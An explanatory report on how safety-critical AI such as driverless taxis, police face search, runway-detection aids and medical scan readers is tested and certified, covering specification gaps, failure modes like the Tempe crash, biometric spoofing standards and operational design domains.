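# Assurance of safety-critical AI: how testing and certification differ between domains

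## What assurance means, and the systems it is applied to

Assurance of safety-critical AI means showing that an AI system is fit for a task in which its mistakes can injure people or deprive them of their liberty. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, police forces search databases of faces for suspects, and hospitals run software that looks for disease in scans. Someone has to decide whether each of these systems may be used, and on what evidence. Carmakers, aviation authorities and medical regulators had established ways of making that decision before the arrival of machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Those ways differ a good deal between fields.

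ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary from three international standards organisations, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on its value and on the conditions in which it holds. For example, "On a dry road this car stops from 50 km/h within so many metres" is a claim, but "This car is safe" is not. For the systems in this report, the claim is that the system meets its safety and legal requirements in use.

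### A car with perfect brakes

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. To test a car's brakes, for example, engineers drive it at a fixed speed, brake and measure the stopping distance. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, in this case by comparing the measured distance with the permitted one. A car can pass every braking test and still fail to notice a pedestrian.

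Validation means checking that the stated requirements are the right ones for the real use. The car fails this check because its requirements covered what happens after the brake command but not what should trigger it. Engineers describe verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system, slogans recorded in both SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* and SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, entries in a reference work on systems engineering. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, points out that someone can verify a product with only the specification, but validation takes insight into who will use it and where.

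Conformity assessment is the procedure of demonstrating that a product meets specified requirements. Certification is an independent party's statement that the demonstration succeeded. A car with correctly certified brakes could still hit a pedestrian, because the certificate gives grounds for confidence in the car's stopping distance, but not in its ability to avoid people.

Not everyone follows these definitions. ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming that a claim about past results is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. Machine-learning developers use "validation data" to mean the examples with which they tune a system while building it. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) still came with a request for comments on how to define all these terms for AI.

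The term "verification" is most confusing in biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, defines "biometric verification" as the automated one-to-one comparison of a person's biometric data with data that the person provided earlier. An engineer verifies the claim that a system meets its specification, whereas a passport gate verifies a traveller's claim to be the person in the passport. A face matcher can therefore perform biometric verification even if no one has verified the matcher itself, so "one-to-one matching" is a safer name for the task.

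Unlike one-to-one matching, one-to-many search compares one face with a whole database to find out who the person is. When this happens without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance, the legal term is remote biometric identification. The European Commission gives unlocking a phone as an example of one-to-one matching. In another of its examples, a camera at a stadium gate looks for banned fans. This camera identifies people, but not remotely, because each fan has to step up to it.

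### From sensor to action

Nearly all these systems share one design. A sensor, usually a camera, turns light into a grid of numbers. A trained network then processes those numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic, which uses many adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. A program feeds the network labelled examples ("pedestrian here", "no pedestrian here") and adjusts the weights a little each time to move the output closer to the label. Developers then usually freeze the weights and install the network.

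What comes out is a score. Write $x$ for the image and $w$ for the weights, and the network computes

$$s = f_w(x),$$

say 0.83 for "pedestrian in this corner of the picture". A separate rule compares the score with a threshold $t$ and reports a detection only if $s \ge t$. A person chose $t$. A lower threshold catches more pedestrians and also more shadows and postboxes. After the threshold comes the action: other software tracks the detected object from frame to frame and decides whether to brake.

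In a face search, the network first turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and the score measures how similar two templates are. The software compares the template from the new picture with every template in the database and returns those that score above the threshold. Many police systems instead return the few candidates with the highest scores.

A car with perfect brakes may still fail to stop because of a problem at any step before braking. If the network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.49 and the threshold is 0.50, the brakes never receive a command, even though every part of the car has worked as built.

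### Why nobody can finish the requirement

Verification needs a stated requirement, which is supposed to be precise and unambiguous. Such a requirement is easy to write for a braking distance, but no one has yet managed to write one for "recognise a pedestrian".

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) shows how hard it is to define "pedestrian". The dictionary definition, a person going on foot, excludes wheelchair users. Using "person" instead includes them, but it also includes passengers on a passing bus and, arguably, a man pictured on a billboard. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain that rules only partly capture human categories, so people also need examples. This is also why developers use machine learning here. If someone could write the rule down, a programmer could code it without a neural network.

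Even with an agreed definition, specifying pedestrian detection would take more work. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes what a specification may have to list: the pedestrian's pose, movement, activity and clothing, the lighting, how much of the body is hidden, and how crowded the street is. The specification may also have to state how far away and how quickly the system must detect pedestrians, and how much uncertainty is permitted, all of which vary with the driving situation.

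*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out safety requirements for SMIRK, an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. The requirements apply to pedestrians within 50 metres and in the camera's view, whatever their size, appearance or upright pose. SMIRK's developers did not design it for people sitting or lying on the road, so someone who has just fallen over is outside the requirements. The developers added the lines on size and appearance only after a formal inspection of their own document. Another requirement is that the component "perform as required in all situations" within its operating conditions, which is nearly circular. The work is careful and the reasoning is published, but even a non-expert could find gaps in it.

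"Recognise this face" is hard to specify for a different reason. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, while "pedestrian" is a vague category. But there is no rule for getting from the pixels to that fact when the person has aged ten years, grown a beard and been photographed with a bad camera. With identical twins, there may be no visible difference for a rule to describe.

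One solution is to treat the dataset as part of the specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* does this, and holds the dataset to the same standards of correctness and completeness. Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification because it is a finite list of cases, whereas a specification covers a possibly infinite set, and the dangerous cases are often the rare ones that a dataset lacks. The two positions are closer than they look, because anyone who treats the dataset as specification must show that it is complete, which the white paper concedes is even harder than for an ordinary written specification.

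### The broken trace

The gap matters more because the older way of assuring software depends so heavily on complete requirements. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers begin with a hazard, such as following another car too closely. They derive a safety goal from it, refine the goal into technical and then software requirements, and write code to meet those. They check each step against the one before. An assessor can then trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps prevent. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires the same trace in both directions.

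A trained network breaks this chain at the last link. Its weights make a taxi brake for a child, but no particular weight corresponds to the sentence "brake for children", and an inspector would learn nothing by reading them all. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation study, CoDANN II, which says that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper attributes this to non-deterministic output, which seems to overstate the problem, since a frozen network will ordinarily give the same answer to the same image every time. But nobody can work out from the requirement which answer it will give to a new image.

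Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the damage. They took the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends and asked which remain usable. For each risk class $a$ in the standard they computed

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)},$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ still works and 0 if it does not, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Then they averaged over the four risk classes.

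| What the assessor has | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| Readable software, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, unreadable software | 26% | 97% |

A deep network that detects pedestrians has both problems, and the table has no row for that combination. The measure is rough because it counts methods regardless of how much each contributes to safety. Still, an assessor who can no longer use half or more of the usual methods cannot assess systems in the same way as before.

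Eight years later, the problem is still open. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) lists the "specification bottleneck" as its first challenge, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), warns that conventional flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour. In practice, the requirements also keep changing. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers who work on car perception. When teams retrain a network or change a sensor, the accuracy targets shift, and the documents lag behind until they no longer describe the current system. This mechanism is plausible, but sixteen interviews, largely from the Swedish car industry, cannot show how common it is.

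*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) offers a partial repair using "perception contracts", which bound a network's output without defining the thing it perceives. Let $h(x,e)$ be the network's output when the true state of the vehicle is $x$ and the surroundings are $e$. A contract $M$ assigns a set of outputs to each state, and it holds if $h(x,e)$ falls inside $M(x)$ for every $x$ and $e$ in a chosen range. For a landing aircraft, this might mean that the error in estimated position never exceeds a fixed amount at a given point on the approach and in given weather. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. These contracts suit quantities that can be measured independently, such as position, but it is much less clear how they would help with judging whether a shape by the kerb is a person.

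### Four systems

This report uses four systems to compare assurance across fields. The first is a taxi that drives with no one at the wheel. The second is a police face search, which compares a picture, perhaps from a street camera, with a database of known faces. The third is a runway-detection aid, which uses a camera on the aircraft to find the runway during the approach and shows the result to the pilots. This puts it in the "assistance" level, the lowest of EASA's levels of AI with a direct link to human decisions. The fourth is a program that reads medical scans and marks possible disease.

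| System | Who can be hurt | How often it decides | Can a person intervene? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Passengers and anyone on or near the road | Many times a second | Rarely in time; remote staff can help a stopped car | US: the maker declares compliance, and some states require a permit; EU: an approval authority |
| Police face search | The person wrongly matched; anyone whose face the system scans | Once per search, or once per passing face with live cameras | Yes, if an officer checks the match before acting | EU: the provider itself or an outside assessor; US: no federal approval |
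| Runway-detection aid | Everyone on board, people on the ground | Many times a second, during approach only | Yes, the pilots can disregard it | An aviation authority |
| Scan-reading program | The patient, through missed disease or needless treatment | Once per scan | Usually, if a doctor also reads the scan | EU: usually an independent body; US: the Food and Drug Administration |

The frequency column shows why simple comparisons of accuracy can be misleading. A taxi that examines ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so an error rate that would be excellent for a scan reader could mean a mistake every few minutes. But the taxi examines another image a tenth of a second later, while a patient may not have another scan for a year.

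The last column reflects three main ways of checking. In self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and can sell it without anyone else's agreement. In approval by an authority, a public body must examine and accept the design before the product goes on sale. In assessment by an independent body, an outside organisation, often a private company that the manufacturer pays, examines the product against the requirements and issues a certificate.

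### Injury and interference with rights

The taxi, the runway aid and the scan reader mainly threaten people's physical safety, while the face search mainly threatens their rights to liberty, privacy and equal treatment, and their freedom to join a demonstration anonymously. The EU's AI Act recognises both kinds of harm in its definition of a "serious incident", which includes a death, serious damage to someone's health, and a breach of the legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in how systems are classified as high-risk. One route is through existing product-safety law, as for medical devices, and another is through a list of sensitive uses that includes biometric identification.

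Physical harm and interference with rights require different evidence. These systems cause physical harm mostly through errors, and people can count it, for example as injuries per million kilometres or cancers missed per thousand scans. A face search can interfere with someone's rights through an error, as when police arrest the wrong man, but it can also do so when it correctly identifies a peaceful protester. In that case, people can't use error rates to decide whether the police should have run the search.

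A single system can raise both safety concerns and other concerns, such as privacy and fairness. A driverless taxi can injure people, and it also films everyone it passes. A scan reader that misses disease more often in one group of patients than in another both injures those patients and treats them unequally.

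## How systems that perceive the world fail

A driverless taxi can fail to brake for a pedestrian because a camera cable has come loose, or because a programmer wrote feet where the braking software expected metres. It can also fail when every part works as built, for example when the detection software gives a pedestrian a confidence score just below the threshold for detection.

A loose cable or a wrong unit makes the car differ from what its designers intended, so a mechanic or a reviewer can find it. The low score involves no such difference. Engineers call this kind of weakness a performance insufficiency. ISO (2022), the international standards body, defines it as a limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a "triggering condition" activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes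 hard on a highway. The insufficiency is the detector's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever led the detector to misread that sign. A car can have such a weakness for years before it encounters a triggering condition.

### Two standards and a supplement

Carmakers handle these problems under two standards. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, covers malfunctions, meaning hardware that breaks and software that departs from its design. It assumes that the intended function is safe as long as it works. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functions that depend on sensing the surroundings, which can be unsafe even when nothing malfunctions.

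ISO 21448 covers both performance insufficiencies and gaps in the requirements, which ISO calls insufficiencies of specification. For example, if SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, misses someone standing in clear view, that is a performance insufficiency. If it misses someone lying on the road, a case outside its requirements, that is an insufficiency of specification.

ISO acknowledges that all of these could be called systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers, but the remedies are different. Replacing a camera with an identical one won't fix a network that misreads signs. The maker has to improve the sensors or the software, restrict where the function may operate, or have it hand control to a person.

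Deciding which of the two standards covers a problem takes some judgement. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) by their origin. It puts damaged hardware, poor calibration and software errors under ISO 26262, and outside interference such as fog under ISO 21448. A separate category covers combinations of causes, which often involve both standards. For example, a scratched lens may do little harm until the sun is low.

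In 2024 ISO added a supplement for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adapts ISO 26262 to AI components that malfunction and extends ISO 21448 to AI components that perform too poorly. The supplement also provides a model for tracing an AI error to its cause, a method for deriving safety requirements for a trained network, and guidance on managing datasets from design to maintenance. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI unrelated to perception, such as software that tunes an engine.

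Under ISO/PAS 8800, each automotive project has to build its own argument that its AI is safe. The document does not specify how good a pedestrian detector has to be, because its drafters considered detailed requirements impossible when uses vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. It concentrates on machine learning in general and, according to ISO, does not cover deep neural networks in detail. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

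### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system logged no sensor or system failures on that trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 44 mph.

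| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
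| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Its labels for her kept changing, which did the most damage by disrupting its prediction of her path. The software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement, although she had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds.

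The car still had room to stop when the label first changed to "bicycle". From the speeds that the NTSB lists, it was then about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of $a = 7$ m/s², and limited how fast the braking could build up to $j = 5$ m/s³. Full braking thus took $t = a/j = 1.4$ seconds to reach, and from a speed of $v = 19.9$ m/s the stopping distance was

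$$d = vt - \frac{jt^3}{6} + \frac{\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2\right)^2}{2a} \approx 42 \text{ metres}.$$

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid hard stops for false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after that delay, the software slowed the car only gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

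The network was only partly to blame. Its unstable labels were a performance insufficiency, but Uber's engineers had chosen to discard an object's history when its label changed and to delay braking, and the software worked as they had designed it. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and the safety operator was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the object's history and to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only soften a collision. ISO published its first document on the safety of the intended functionality the year after the crash.

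### Unfamiliar objects, new hospitals

Rare objects are a problem because training data contains few examples of them. In 2017 Volvo staff told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the company's large-animal detection system, developed around Swedish moose, misjudged the distance to kangaroos. The software used the ground as its reference, so a kangaroo in mid-hop appeared further away than it was.

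Overall accuracy barely changes when a network consistently misses a rare object. If the object appears in one image out of 100,000 and the network misses it every time, accuracy falls by a thousandth of a percentage point. Common objects can also be hard to detect. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes a way of choosing test images by risk. The selected images contained many small and partly hidden pedestrians, and the paper reports high miss rates for them.

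A kangaroo is rare in Sweden but not in Australia, so the Volvo case is also an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a system and the data that it meets in use. Suppose that images $x$ and correct answers $y$ occur with some distribution $P$ in the test and another distribution $Q$ in use. A test estimates the error rate

$$R_P = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f_w(x) \neq y\right],$$

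where $f_w(x)$ here stands for the network's final answer. The people on the road need to know $R_Q$, and unless someone can show that $P$ and $Q$ are alike, a good value for $R_P$ is weak evidence about it.

A network that detects disease in X-rays can perform much worse on images from a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network. The network trained on data from both institutions reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University, which had supplied no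 training data.

Part of the explanation was an incidental cue, something that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about one in a hundred at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined data, but that shortcut was no use in Indiana. The researchers showed that a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

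Incidental cues are a problem for assessors because they raise a network's score on any test that uses the same sources as the training data. The network looks better to the developer, and only data from other sources can reveal that it has not improved.

### High scores for wrong answers

It would help if a network's score dropped whenever its answer was wrong, but often it doesn't. Many classifiers turn their raw outputs $z_1, z_2, \dots$ for the possible classes into shares that add up to one:

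$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A classifier whose only classes are "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian" has to divide a total score of 1 among those three when it encounters a kangaroo, and one of them can still get 0.95. Developers can add a class for unknown objects. Uber's software had one, but in the Tempe crash it treated unknown objects as stationary.

A face search has a similar weakness when the person in the picture is not in the database. Some face is always the most similar, and a system with no threshold, or one set too low, returns that face as a candidate. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as "a confident false match, with no signal that the returned identity is spurious".

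The experiment also shows that a threshold set using good pictures can fail on poor ones. The researchers used good police photographs of 2,123 men to search databases of up to about 12,900 people, and set a single threshold of 0.495. With these photographs, the system correctly recognised that a man was in the database about 99% of the time or more. When the researchers shrank the search pictures to 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged them again, keeping the same threshold, it did so less than 2% of the time.

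Even with the threshold lowered to around 0.3, the best value the researchers found for these bad pictures, the system accepted 63 to 72% of the men who were in the database and reported a match in 28 to 38% of searches for men who were not. No police force could choose its threshold that well, because it doesn't know in advance how bad the next picture will be. The pictures were artificially degraded and all the men were Black, so the exact rates may not carry over to street cameras or to other groups.

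Researchers seem to disagree about whether poor-quality images cause more false matches. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found that false matches were most common when image quality was near normal, while blur and low resolution mainly caused missed matches. They used computer-generated faces, a database of only 167 people and one open-source system. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, warns that heavy blur or very low resolution can raise the rate of false identifications.

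The findings are compatible if the threshold explains the difference. With a fixed threshold, a blurred picture lowers all the scores, and the search comes back empty. If an investigator lowers the threshold, or asks for the best few candidates whatever their scores, the search will return someone, and the worse the picture, the less likely it is to be the right person. As many police systems return a list of candidates, false matches are the more worrying error there. (Cuellar and colleagues did find that low contrast and excessive brightness produced many false matches, so the kind of degradation matters as well.)

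The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he had not committed. US police arrested him after a face recognition search that used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no corroborating evidence, so the picture was only part of the failure. By March 2026, the US had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false face matches.

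### Errors in common

Engineers usually guard against the failure of one component by adding another. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians, a lidar misses 1%, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 times. But if the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the miss rate of each. With a correlation of only 0.3, this comes to about 31 in 10,000, so most of the expected benefit has gone.

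Sunlight can impair two kinds of sensor at once. In tests of a driving system that combines camera and lidar, *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and safety violations became much more frequent. A camera knocked out of position rarely caused a violation, because the software could correct for it with lidar data, but a displaced lidar was among the most dangerous faults. Possenti and colleagues add that software which combines sensors can hide that one of them is deteriorating, and which one it is.

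Running several networks on the same image has the same limit. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, show that for any way of combining several detectors' results,

$$\text{Cer} \le \text{reliability} \le \text{Cov},$$

where Cer is the share of objects that all the detectors get right and Cov the share that at least one gets right. Suppose that a street contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Cer is then 1/3 and Cov is 2/3. A good voting rule may rescue the bicycle, but no voting rule can rescue the dog.

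In the face-search experiment, Pangelinan and colleagues measured how often ten networks made the same errors. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. In searches with good pictures of men who were not in the database, any two networks named the same wrong man 35 to 40% of the time, and all ten did so 6 to 8% of the time. If the errors had been unrelated, two networks would hardly ever have picked the same man out of thousands. Networks with different designs and training data might agree less often, but the researchers did not test any.

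Agreement between the networks was still useful evidence. Even with the worst pictures, when the man pictured was in the database and all ten networks agreed on a match, they were right at least 97% of the time. Ten similar networks are better than one, but an assessor can't treat their results as independent.

### Deliberate deception

Unlike sunlight and fog, people can deliberately exploit a system's weaknesses. They can alter an object in or beside the road so that a car misreads it, or try to fool a face-recognition camera with a photograph or a mask. They can also bypass the camera and feed a prepared image or video into the software behind it.

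Biometrics has a standard test for fakes shown to a camera, called presentation attacks. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, a laboratory presents fakes to the system and measures the share of fakes that it accepts as genuine and the share of genuine people that it rejects as fakes. The laboratory has to report the first rate separately for each type of fake, because a system that stops every paper photograph could have a good average despite being weak against masks. The standard covers how to measure and report these rates but sets no pass mark.

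The test does not cover injection attacks, in which an attacker inserts false images that never pass through the lens. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification for these attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. It describes how attackers can insert false images, what defences exist, and how evaluators should test those defences. A system can do very well against masks and still accept an injected video, so a buyer who needs protection against both should ask for both results.

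Vehicle rules have no close equivalent. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses to ISO/SAE 21434. That standard requires manufacturers to manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life, but it doesn't specify a set of altered objects to test the car with or require manufacturers to report how often the objects deceive it. It is also unclear which standard covers an altered road sign, because whoever altered it has not broken into anything. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by other road users, but its definition of misuse excludes actions intended to cause harm. Mathematical proofs of robustness can rule out some deceptions, mostly those that involve small changes to an image.

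### What an average hides

A system can score well on average and still fail in all of these ways. The clearest recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 general-purpose AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The study grouped the questions into 136 sets of four close variants and asked each model every question six times.

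On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%.

Some drop of this kind is expected from arithmetic alone, but its size shows how the errors are distributed. Gemini 4 Carbon got 95.6% right on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would get a full set of 16 right only 49% of the time, as $0.956^{16} \approx 0.49$. It managed 80.5%, so its errors must have been concentrated on particular questions. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The other three variants caused few errors, so testing only those would have given no reason to expect the failure.

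About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. People did best on the visual questions, which were the hardest for the models. An assessor who relies on intuition to choose difficult images will therefore tend to test the wrong ones. Letting the models reason for longer helped a great deal with mathematics but very little with vision. Only 4% of the wrong answers avoided committing to a definite answer.

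The percentages should not be applied to a driverless taxi, because these models are not pedestrian detectors and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed. The method would transfer more easily. Showing a car's frozen network the same image again would tell an assessor little, but making small changes to the scene could reveal a lot. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another visual test of general-purpose models, also suggests that models share errors. Before GPT-6-Astra was added, 16% of its 2,876 items had been answered wrongly by all eight models in all three runs.

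Averages can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises the usual scores for object detection because they treat many kinds of error alike, whatever the danger. To stop in a distance $d$ from a speed $v$, a car must brake at $v^2/2d$. If a car at 50 km/h detects a stationary object late but still 80 metres away, it can stop by braking at a gentle 1.2 m/s². At 15 metres it needs 6.4 m/s², which is an emergency stop. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues graded errors in two public driving datasets by the braking or steering each would demand. Between 65 and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. Their method helps find the errors that deserve attention, but they note that it can't replace tests of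 the whole car.

### Which failures matter where

For a driverless taxi, the main problems are rare objects, labels that keep changing and conditions that affect several sensors at once. Nobody controls what appears on a public street, and the car has to act within seconds. It sees the same object in many frames, which should help it recover from an error in one. But in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever it changed the object's label.

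In a police face search, most failures come from poor pictures and from people who are not in the database. Street cameras record suspects who aren't posing, and investigators can't know beforehand whether the person they want is on file. Error rates also differ between groups of people. A passport gate uses similar networks in much easier conditions, with good light and a traveller who faces the camera. The Federation of American Scientists puts errors in such controlled settings at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. Deception matters more at the gate, because an impostor has a strong motive and can prepare in advance.

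Hospitals usually have good images and patients who hold still, so blur and attacks are less of a problem for a scan-reading program. Its typical problems are distribution shift and reliance on incidental cues, because scanners, patients and disease rates vary between hospitals. These errors are hard to notice in daily use. A driverless taxi that misses a pedestrian can cause an accident immediately, whereas a patient may not find out for months that the program missed a tumour.

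The runway-detection aid has the narrowest task of the four. Runway markings follow common rules, and the aircraft approaches from a predictable direction. Its main difficulties are probably haze, glare, snow and airports missing from the training data. A second camera would help little with haze, which would obscure both cameras' views.

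## Stated operating conditions and testing by scenario

A system with known weaknesses can still be safe if it is kept away from the conditions that trigger them. For example, a self-driving taxi whose cameras work badly in fog can be safe if it never drives in fog. The conditions a driving system is designed for, such as road type, weather and speed, are called its operational design domain (ODD).

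The manufacturer sets the boundaries of a driverless car's operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU and which the Commission has since amended, requires the car to detect rain, snow, fog, the time of day, the light, the road markings and the type of road, and to anticipate leaving its ODD. At the boundary, the car must stop in the safest place available, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s². The ODD therefore determines both what engineers have to test and when the car has to stop.

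A list of permitted ranges is not enough, because conditions interact. For example, how tightly a car can turn depends on its speed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another.

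### Intended purpose, indications for use and aviation

EU law has a similar but looser concept than the ODD, called the "intended purpose". The AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The definition does not require measurable limits on those conditions. Its main function is legal, because the intended purpose largely determines whether a system counts as high-risk.

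In the US, the maker of a medical device states the device's "indications for use", which are the disease or condition it diagnoses or treats and the patients the maker intends it for. A hospital can follow the indications and still give a program images unlike any it was tested on. The pneumonia networks described earlier did worse on X-rays from Indiana, although the disease and the kind of image were the same.

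Aviation's concept of the ODD is the closest to the automotive one. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA defines the ODD much as carmakers do, but applies it to any AI-based system and to the trained components inside one. For the runway-detection aid, the ODD might cover visibility, the position of the sun, the angle of approach and a list of airports. An aircraft that leaves this domain can't pull over as a car can, so the pilots have to continue the approach without the aid.

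### What a face search would have to declare

A police face search could also have an ODD, covering the camera, the lighting, the people searched for and the database. For example, it might require an adult's face, evenly lit and turned no more than 20 degrees from the camera, with at least 60 pixels between the eyes, and a database of at most a million photographs, all less than ten years old. Such limits matter because a threshold that suits good pictures can fail on poor ones, as in the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues. A larger database also makes it more likely that a stranger will resemble someone in it.

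The software could count the pixels and reject a picture with too few, but it could not check whether the person in the picture is in the database, which matters just as much.

The AI Act comes close to requiring such a declaration. Providers of high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification, must supply instructions that state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give results for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. But a provider could probably satisfy much of this with a sentence such as "accuracy may fall in poor light", and the Act does not require the software to be designed to reject a picture taken outside the stated conditions. The US has no comparable federal requirement.

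### From a street scene to a set of tests

Dangerous situations are so rare that testing a driverless car by driving it and counting crashes would require an impractical distance. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an alternative from the German research project PEGASUS, in which testers deliberately build situations and vary them. Two ISO standards support this approach. ISO 34503 provides a common way to specify an operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating safety by scenario and groups hazards by whether they disturb the car's perception, its judgement of traffic or its control of its own movement.

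Suppose a taxi's operational design domain (ODD) is a city centre. Testers describe a situation in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They then choose what can vary and give each parameter a range, such as 20 to 60 km/h for the car's speed. Engineers call the result a logical scenario. Picking one value from each range gives a concrete scenario that testers can run. They run a great many of these in simulation, repeat some on a track with a dummy pedestrian, and also drive on public roads, where they may meet situations that nobody thought of. Finally, they argue that the tests together cover the ODD.

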